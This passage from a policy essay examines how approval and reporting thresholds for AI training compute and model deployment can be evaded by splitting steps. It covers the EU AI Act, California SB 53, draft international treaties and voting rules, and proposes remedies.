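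Courts have the least to gain from the result, but they are often slow. Liberty announced its fourth transaction in June 2010 and got its final ruling in September 2011. The Trade Desk case took only about a month, because both sides agreed that it raised only a question of law. Whether a bridge's first stage is useful on its own is a question of fact, and the council might finish building that stage before a court could decide.

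A chair can rule on whether the steps are one decision before the first vote, when joining them still protects the opponents. But the chair may be the proposer or the proposer's ally. A right of appeal only moves this problem to the members who hear the appeal, as it does in disputes over which threshold applies.

A plan's opponents have the best reason to notice that it is being split. In the council of nine, that means any four members, but if those four could join any items they liked, they could also block unrelated projects such as the two playgrounds. People who ask for steps to be joined can have other motives too. In 2000 a hostile bidder offering $45 a share for the American company Dexter asked a court to require a shareholder vote on one of Dexter's asset sales by treating it as part of a larger sell-off, but the court refused. Shareholders were already due to vote on a rival merger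 worth $62.50 a share, and voting down the asset sale could have endangered it.

Four members could therefore have the right to demand a ruling, but not to make it. An auditor or outside lawyer whom both sides accept could make the ruling within a few days, before the first vote. The proposer knows most about the plan, so he should have to show that the first step would be worth taking even if the next never happened. If he can't, the council votes on the whole plan at once and needs six votes to pass it.

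## Approving large AI training runs

Governments that regulate large AI models also rely on size limits, and they have to decide which steps to count together toward a limit, because developers rarely build a model in one step. A training run is a computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. Developers of language models start with pre-training, a long run on a huge collection of text. They then carry out shorter stages, such as fine-tuning on selected examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Each stage starts from the parameters the previous one produced.

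The usual trigger is the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For many large language models the total is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 6×10^25 FLOP, which is a 6 followed by 25 zeros.

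A limit on computation is less direct than a limit on what a model can do, as Belfield (2024) acknowledges in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, but a developer can estimate the computation before training. Often nobody knows what a model can do until after it is trained, or even released. A limit on computation also doesn't affect most developers, because only a few companies can afford the largest runs.

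### Limits that trigger duties

The training compute thresholds now in law don't require anyone's consent. The European Union's *AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market, must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against theft, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

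California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 computing operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes its main requirements as written governance frameworks and reports of safety incidents. Neither law requires a developer to get a regulator's permission or win a vote before training. A developer who splits a run can therefore avoid only the duties these laws impose, but lawmakers still have to specify which stages count as one run.

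### What goes into the EU total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission counts training compute. They aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a model begins with the large pre-training run, and everything the provider later does to it, or has someone else do, belongs to the same model, even after release. In the council's terms, this is a lifetime total for each project, with no look-back window. A new pre-training run starts a new model and a new total.

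The Commission also lists what a provider has to include when it checks a model against the 10^25 limit:

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
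| Training a parent model that this one learns to imitate (distillation) | No |
| Training a separate model that scores this one's answers | No |
| Safety tests, and experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 samples counts. Reinforcement learning is not listed separately, but the general rule covers it, since any computation that directly changes the parameters counts.

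If the parent model's compute is left out of the count, a company can spend 2×10^26 FLOP on a parent and then 8×10^24 on a smaller model that imitates it, and the smaller model stays below the 10^25 limit even though it owes much of its ability to the parent. The parent's compute is counted separately, so the rules still apply to the company if it also sells the parent in the EU. The Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model below the limit if that model is as capable as the most advanced ones.

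A provider must estimate a model's total training compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above the limit of 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission then. If not, it must keep counting for as long as the model exists. For example, a provider that plans a base run of 6×10^24 FLOP and two further stages of 3×10^24 each should notify the Commission before the base run, even though the total will pass 10^25 only in the last stage. If it decides on the last stage later, it has to notify the Commission at that point.

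Total training compute is less exact than the price on a signed contract. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a provider can honestly report 9×10^24 floating-point operations for a model that took 1.1×10^25.

### When another company trains the next stage

Many companies fine-tune models that somebody else built. If each company had to count all the original training as its own, a firm that spent a few hundred dollars adapting a large model would have the same duties as the company that built it.

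Under the Commission's rule, a company that modifies another's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original took. The Commission expects a change of that size to alter the model's abilities or risks significantly. The limit is a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation. A company that exceeds a third has to document only its own changes. But if the original was above the 10^25 limit or otherwise in the stricter class, the modified model is also in that class, and the company must assess and reduce its risks.

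The guidelines don't specify how to add up successive modifications. Suppose a company takes another developer's model, trained with 6×10^25 FLOP, and modifies it twice, using 1.5×10^25 FLOP each time. Each modification uses at most a quarter of the compute already spent on the model, but together they use half of the original amount. The original developer would have to count both stages, but it isn't clear that this company would.

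A chain of companies can go further. If each adds exactly a third to the training compute of the model it receives, none exceeds the limit, but after n modifications the total is (4/3)^n times the first model's, or about 2.4 times after three. This works only if "original" means the model each company received rather than the one that started the chain.

The same uncertainty can leave a model above 10^25 with nobody responsible for the stricter duties. This could happen if the base run is again 6×10^24 but a different company trains each of the two later stages. The second company adds 3×10^24, half the base run, and becomes a provider, but its model's total is only 9×10^24. The third company also adds 3×10^24, which brings the total to 1.2×10^25. It has added exactly a third of the total for the model it received, so it isn't the provider if that is the comparison used. The Commission could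 still designate the model, and it treats the one-third rule as an indication to be checked case by case.

The third company would be better off knowing the total compute used before its own stage. If it can't know or estimate that total, and the original model was below the stricter class, the Commission replaces the limit with a third of 10^23. The company's stage is about 90 times that size, so it would not escape the rule.

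### The same three stages under each law

California counts training compute as a single running total. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the 10^26 limit includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Orrick's list doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation, so a developer near the limit might have to argue about whether generating data counts as training.

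An earlier California bill, Senate Bill 1047, didn't become law. Until 2027, it would have covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. It would also have covered a model fine-tuned with at least 3×10^25 operations, but only if the starting model was already covered. That condition makes the bill a useful comparison.

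Now take a base run of 6×10^25 FLOP, followed by two stages of 3×10^25 each, for a total of 1.2×10^26:

| Rule | One company trains all three stages | A different company trains each stage |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered from the base run | First two covered, third uncertain because it adds exactly a third |
| California Senate Bill 53 | Covered once the total passes 10^26, in the last stage | Depends on whether the last company has to count the others' computation |
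| California Senate Bill 1047 (not enacted) | Not covered, if later stages count only as fine-tuning | Not covered, on the same reading |

A company that plans all three stages may come under Senate Bill 53 before the last one, because the law also applies to anyone who has "initiated the training" of such a model, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. On the reading in the table, Senate Bill 1047 would not have covered any of the three stages. The base run was too small to make the model a covered one, so the later stages couldn't trigger the limit for fine-tuning. With a base run of 1.1×10^26, each later stage would have been large enough to count, but stages of 2×10^25 would have been too small, however many the company added.

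### Drafts that require approval

Two published proposals go further and would require consent for large runs. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty for an organisation, modelled on Intelsat, that would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. A member country would need the organisation's approval to train a model using more than 10^27 FLOP, and would have to accept oversight to check that the model couldn't meaningfully automate AI research.

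The stages in the table total far less than that limit. If every stage were ten times larger, the total would be 1.2×10^27, but no single stage would exceed 6×10^26. The draft applies the limit to training a "model", which suggests adding the stages together. But it doesn't define training or mention later stages, so a member could argue that each stage counts separately. A real treaty would need to settle this. Forethought describes the note as unfinished and probably wrong in its details.

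The draft also lists major decisions that need more than a simple majority. Approving a member's run and changing the 10^27 limit are not on the list, so presumably the same ordinary vote would be enough for either. A member with enough support could then ask the organisation to raise the limit instead of approving the run. That would take no more votes and would also free the run from oversight.

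The other proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, AI much more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest much lower limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
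| Above 10^22 and up to 10^24 | Written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Any later stage (post-training) above 10^23 | Banned |

The middle band is the strictest form of multi-party approval because either country's inspectors can refuse. The ban on large later stages is mainly meant for models that already exist. Developers have released many of these openly, so an agreement can't stop people from using them, but it can limit how much anyone changes them.

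The draft defines post-training as a run that takes place after pre-training, so each stage counts as a separate run. Its article on training has no clause that adds linked runs together. The example's base run would be banned outright, but if every stage were 10,000 times smaller, splitting the training would avoid approval. A base run of 6×10^21 and two stages of 3×10^21 each would total 1.2×10^22, and none of the three would need approval.

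This matters little at that size, because Scher and colleagues consider models trained with about 10^22 FLOP harmless so far. It matters more near the banned amount. A developer could train a model with just under 10^24 FLOP and then add ten stages of just under 10^23 each, for a total of nearly 2×10^24. The inspectors would have to approve every stage and could refuse any of them, but the draft has no provision for alerting them that the total has passed the banned amount. One added sentence could fix this by applying each limit to all the computation that has gone into a model.

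The draft does have a rule against splitting, but it applies to computer chips. Countries must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility, and they may not break up a cluster to get below that size. This partly makes up for the missing total by delaying developers, as a look-back window would. Sixteen H100s need about a week for 10^22 FLOP, so a series of small runs on one unmonitored cluster would take about two years to reach 10^24.

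### Silence and exceptions

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related MIRI draft from If Anyone Builds It, has the same limits on training but a different approval procedure. A country reports a planned run to an international agency, and the run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes, but splitting a large run into smaller ones still creates more deadlines that it could miss. Under the two-inspector rule, silence blocks the run, so splitting it only creates more chances for a refusal.

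The related draft also makes it easier to change the limit than to grant an exception to it. Letting one medical model exceed 10^24 FLOP takes two-thirds of a 15-member council, or ten votes. Raising the limit for everyone takes a majority of the members who vote, which could be six if only ten attend. Supporters who can't win the vote for an exception might change the rule first, as in the US Senate. The agency's technical staff would still have to propose the change, and a fundamental revision of the treaty's purposes needs every country's agreement. Scher and colleagues prevent this tactic by giving every council member, at first only the United States and China, a veto over both exceptions and new limits.

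### Safety cases for runs that continue

Regulators could also approve a run based on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to provide them. Belfield describes how governments might phase in this requirement for AI. Companies would begin by notifying the government of large runs, then submit a risk assessment or safety case before each one, and eventually need a regulator's permission to start. Regulators already work this way with rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

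Requiring approval for each run suits large pre-training runs, because the company plans them for months and they have a clear start. Reinforcement learning is harder to divide into runs, because the company can stop, save the model, test it and continue from the same point a week later. If every restart counts as a new run, the company has to write a new safety case after each routine interruption. If everything up to release counts as one run, a safety case written at the start may have to cover a model that has since become far more capable.

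The tests for joining steps help less here than they did with the bridge. Unlike half a bridge, a model saved partway through training usually works, so every stage would count as separate under the test of independent usefulness. Under the end-result test, the stages would be joined if the developer had planned them all, but it may not know in advance how long it will keep training. A regulator could avoid both problems by keeping a running total of computation and requiring a new case whenever the total passes a set multiple of the amount in the last case, regardless of how many times the developer stopped.

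Adding the stages together shouldn't mean approving them all at once, though. As with the council's bus trial, an early stage can show whether the next is worth its risk, and here the developer learns most of what it needs to know only by training. It makes sense to use the total to decide whether a stage needs approval, but to decide on later stages only after seeing the results of earlier ones. Tests during training could also make the next decision come sooner. Both MIRI drafts let the international body pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring shows worrying abilities.

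### Whether computation is still a good measure

All these rules depend on a link between computation and capability, which weakens as better algorithms and training data let developers build equally capable models with less computation. If the required computation halved every year, a model that once took 8×10^25 FLOP would take 10^25 FLOP three years later. A fixed computation limit therefore becomes looser over time because more capable models fit below it, unlike a fixed money limit, which inflation makes stricter.

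There was evidence of this by 2025. Scher and colleagues estimated that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they considered near the state of the art that August, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's limit. The limit can also cover too many models, because companies keep spending more on training. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months, and that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update the limit, which dates from 2023.

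The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the limit when necessary to keep up with the technology. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but as of April the Commission hadn't committed to a change. It calls computation an imperfect proxy but the best one currently available. It can correct individual mistakes by designating a capable model below the limit, or by accepting a provider's evidence that a model above it isn't among the most advanced.

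These corrections work better for duties than for permission to train, because an approval rule has to apply before anyone can test the model. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on computation limits set low enough to leave a margin, and would restrict research into better algorithms to preserve that margin. This answers the objection consistently, but it requires governments to control research as well as large computers, which is far more demanding than counting FLOP.

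Belfield makes a narrower claim. In his proposals, he assumes that more computation will keep producing more capable models, and he accepts that the case for them would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training across many sites.

Better algorithms also make it harder to add up training stages from different years. A running total counts a FLOP from 2023 and one from 2026 equally, although the later one may add much more capability. A rule can set a separate, lower limit for later stages, as MIRI's drafts do, but without a running total as well, a developer can stay under it by adding one small stage after another.

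## Approving the deployment of an AI system

Training can be measured by the total computation it uses, but deployment, meaning making a trained model available for use, has no comparable total. A developer can widen a deployment by admitting more users, connecting the model to more tools, giving it more permissions (to spend money, for example), or replacing it with a newer version. A thousand users whose model can make payments may pose more risk than a million who can only ask it questions, and there is no agreed way to weigh permissions against the number of users. A proposer who needs a supermajority to deploy a system can therefore get approval for a small release and enlarge it later through changes that look like maintenance.

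Forethought's draft treaty for an international AGI project includes voting rules for deployment. The project would also have to approve its members' largest training runs. No such project exists, so the treaty can show how a voting rule might fail but not how governments would behave under it.

### Release or update

Countries in the project would vote in proportion to their equity, and the United States would hold 52% of it. Forethought's draft requires a two-thirds majority for a list of major decisions, which includes choosing the company that builds AGI, limiting the values the AI is trained to follow, deploying a model, releasing its weights (its parameters, which let anyone with enough computers run it) and amending the treaty. All other decisions require a simple majority.

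Forethought wants the United States to be able to settle most questions alone because this makes decisions faster and makes the country more likely to join. According to a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter edition of the same text, the plan assumes the US wouldn't accept less influence. The two-thirds rule is meant to limit American power over the most important decisions.

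The draft lists "when to deploy a model" as a major decision, which clearly covers a first release but may not cover later changes. Suppose two-thirds of the votes approve a model that answers questions for 1,000 companies. Over the next year, the US proposes opening it to the public, letting it browse the web, letting it make payments, and replacing it with a more capable version. If each change is an update, and updates are ordinary decisions, the US can pass all four with its own 52 points. Anyone can then use a more capable model that spends money, although two-thirds approved only a question-answering service for companies.

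Most of the tests for whether several steps are one decision wouldn't help the other members, because each update is useful on its own. They would have to show that the US had planned all four updates from the start.

The draft also doesn't specify who decides whether a change is an update. If that is an ordinary decision, the US makes it alone. Intelsat required a two-thirds vote to overrule the chairman. That rule would help here only if the chairman disagreed with the US, because the other members could never hold more than 48 of 100 points, too few to overrule a chairman who sided with the US.

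### When 52 points are two-thirds

Even if everyone agrees that a release is a major decision, the US may not need anyone else's vote. The other founding members would together hold 15 points of equity. Another 10 would be reserved for countries in good standing, meaning those that don't train the largest models without permission. Newer members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23, but companies wouldn't get votes.

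If T is the total equity that carries votes, the US has two-thirds by itself when

52 ≥ (2/3) × T, or T ≤ 78.

The total depends on who buys the 23 points and on whether the reserved 10 carry votes:

| Who votes | Voting equity | US share of the vote | Extra points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founding members and the reserved equity | 77 | 67.5% | None |
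| Founding members and countries that buy all 23 points | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All of these | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

The reserved equity may well carry no votes, because Forethought's main text gives seats on the board of governors only to countries with more than 1% of the investment, and countries would receive the reserved equity without investing. If it carries no votes, the US could make every major decision alone until other countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points. If companies bought 12 or more, other countries could never buy enough to end that control.

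Forethought proposes selling the 23 points in stages to pay for successive training runs, so the US would start above two-thirds on either reading. It might still be above two-thirds when the project first had to decide what counts as an update.

The main text prevents this with a second condition, which requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision. The nine founding members are the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Six must agree, so the US needs five of the other eight, whatever their shares. While voting equity is 78 points or less, this condition is the only limit on the US in major decisions. It still matters above 78, because the US could otherwise get the points it lacks from newer members that depend on it.

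The draft treaty doesn't require the founding members' agreement, probably by oversight. This requirement would need to cover amendments as well as deployments. If it covered only deployments, the US could use its two-thirds of the votes to delete the requirement and then deploy the model. Amending the treaty already takes two-thirds of the votes, which appears to protect the voting rules from change, but the US could meet that threshold.

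When Intelsat's members couldn't agree unanimously on certain key decisions, its early rules required the dominant member, the US, to win votes from other members however large its own share was. From 1964 to 1973, these decisions needed the US vote plus 12.5% from other members, according to Forethought's survey of international organisations, which relied partly on conversations with language models. After 60 days, the 12.5% requirement fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including satellite launches, and the US could then pass them without European support.

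As a technical safeguard, Forethought also suggests encrypting the model's weights and giving each founding member part of the key, so that unlocking the model would take two-thirds of the members. One way is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the key in a curve and gives each member one point on it. With nine members and a suitable curve, any six points are enough to recover the key, but five reveal nothing about it. This would stop the US from releasing a locked model on its own, even if it won the vote. But once six members had unlocked a model for 1,000 companies, its operators could open it to the public without asking for the key again.

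### When developers test a model again

AI companies already have to decide when a changed model needs new safety tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compares the triggers in three companies' safety frameworks, which are based on "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew 64-fold in small steps, these rules would require six, three and two rounds of tests respectively.

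Because growth in effective compute accumulates between tests, a company can't avoid testing by dividing an upgrade into small ones. But new tools or permissions don't change effective compute, so they may not trigger a test. The triggers lead only to tests and reports, which are carried out by the company that wants to release the model. Companies revise their frameworks often, so the exact multiples that trigger tests may be out of date.

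The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more kinds of change. A signatory has to explain why it considers a powerful model's risks acceptable. If something materially undermines that explanation, such as further training or access to new tools, the company has to assess the risks again. When the company makes the change itself, it must finish the assessment before releasing the new version. These rules cover most ways a deployment can grow, but the company makes the first judgment about whether a change is material, and it doesn't need anyone's vote.

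Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a stricter system for an AGI project run by the US government. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after set increases in effective compute, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. A board of technical experts, given legal authority by Congress, would approve or reject both new models and expanded permissions. Listing expanded permissions separately from new models closes the gap in Forethought's list, at least for updates that give a model more power to act.

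### The joint OpenAI–Microsoft board

Microsoft and OpenAI have tried something closer to multi-party approval. In an account for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) describes a Deployment Safety Board that the two companies ran jointly under procedures dating from 2021. They agreed on capability levels at which the board would have to review a model before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft then carried out its own review of the finished product.

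In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had run an early test of GPT-4 in India in 2022, on users of its search engine Bing, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation.

In 2023, Microsoft gave a different account of its Indian tests, saying that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020 with "earlier models", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. If Microsoft later put GPT-4 into a test that was already running, its staff may have thought of the change as an update. This is a guess, and they may instead have ignored the board. In either case, the board could withhold its consent but could not stop Microsoft from running the model.

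The joint board also reviewed changes to GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three controversial enhancements. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly learned later that it had approved only one. If the directors had received the joint board's decisions directly, they wouldn't have had to rely on Altman's word.

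A later dispute concerned whether a new version needed a review. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required. Piedmont Exedra reports that an expert witness for Musk, asked to assume this was true, said a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

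OpenAI has since set up a Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations as models reach "each new level of capability", according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. Someone must still decide whether a new version has reached a new level.

### Releasing a model in stages

Dividing the approval of a deployment into parts can also be a precaution. Business Today's *OpenAI's next flagship AI model faces launch delay* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff the US government would approve access to a new model, GPT-5.6, "customer by customer" during a preview period. This division gave the government more control over the deployment and did not make approval easier for OpenAI to obtain.

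A preview limits how many people a flawed model can harm, and it may reveal the flaw before more people get access. Larger previews are more likely to do so. If a model would do something seriously harmful for one customer in 10,000, a preview with 200 customers has only about a 2% chance of revealing the problem through ordinary use. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 customers. Expert testers may find the flaw sooner, but a small preview followed immediately by general release provides little evidence about rare failures. Several stages of increasing size are better, provided that the developer reviews the results before each one.

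If officials approve customers one at a time, they could find each of 5,000 customers trustworthy without ever considering whether 5,000 companies should have the model. It would make sense for them to also review the whole deployment when it reaches certain sizes.

The body that approves a deployment must also be able to end it. Under Forethought's draft, withdrawing a model is presumably an ordinary decision, so the US could withdraw one alone, but the other members would need US support. A six-month trial that they voted for might therefore become permanent. The project could prevent this by making each approval expire. Continuing the trial would then need another two-thirds vote, and the model would go offline if the vote failed.

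A developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have copied. Releasing weights to a few companies "as a trial" could therefore be impossible to undo, so even a limited release should need the two-thirds vote.

### Three remedies

The project could reverse the default and require two-thirds approval for any decision not listed as ordinary. Updates that were hard to classify would then need two-thirds approval, but so would urgent security patches, unless the list included them. The US might also refuse to join a project that required two-thirds approval for so much of its work. If the list included "maintenance", members would soon disagree about whether adding a payment tool counted.

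Another remedy is to compare each update with the last version that two-thirds approved. Suppose an update needs two-thirds approval if it raises a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities by 20% or more. If the project compares each version only with the one before, five updates of 19% each would multiply the score by about 2.4 without a supermajority vote. If it instead compares each version with the last approved one, the second update would need the vote because the score would be 42% higher.

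The same method works for users, tools and permissions, even though they have no common unit, because each can have its own limit. Each approval would state how many people may use the model and which of them may use which tools and permissions. An update that exceeded any of these limits would need a two-thirds vote. The US could ask for generous limits at the start, but the other members would see them before voting. The test score is a harder problem because a test may miss a new ability.

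The third remedy is to let a minority demand the higher vote. If this took three founding members, they could force a vote on a doubtful update but couldn't block it alone, since the other six of the nine would be enough to approve it. If it took four, any group that could demand a vote could also block the update. Three members could still cause a lot of delay by demanding votes on everything, so the project would have to limit how often they could do this or let urgent fixes take effect before the vote.

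The remedies would treat four changes differently:

| Change | Unlisted decisions need two-thirds | Compare with the last approved version | Three founding members can demand two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Two-thirds, unless listed as ordinary | Simple majority | Simple majority, unless three demand more |
| Five upgrades of 19% each | Two-thirds every time | Two-thirds for the second and fourth | Two-thirds whenever three demand it |
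| Payment tool outside the approved limits | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | Two-thirds if three demand it |
| Withdrawing a dangerous model | Two-thirds, unless listed as ordinary | Simple majority | Simple majority, unless three demand more |

Comparing each update with the last approved version fits the problem best, because small fixes can go ahead without a vote but a long series of them would still require one. A right to demand a vote could cover changes that the tests and limits miss, but it shouldn't apply to withdrawals, where delay could be dangerous. To use this right, members would need advance notice of every update. All three remedies also need the founding members' agreement as a second condition. Without that condition, and with voting equity at 78 points or less, the US would win the two-thirds vote alone.
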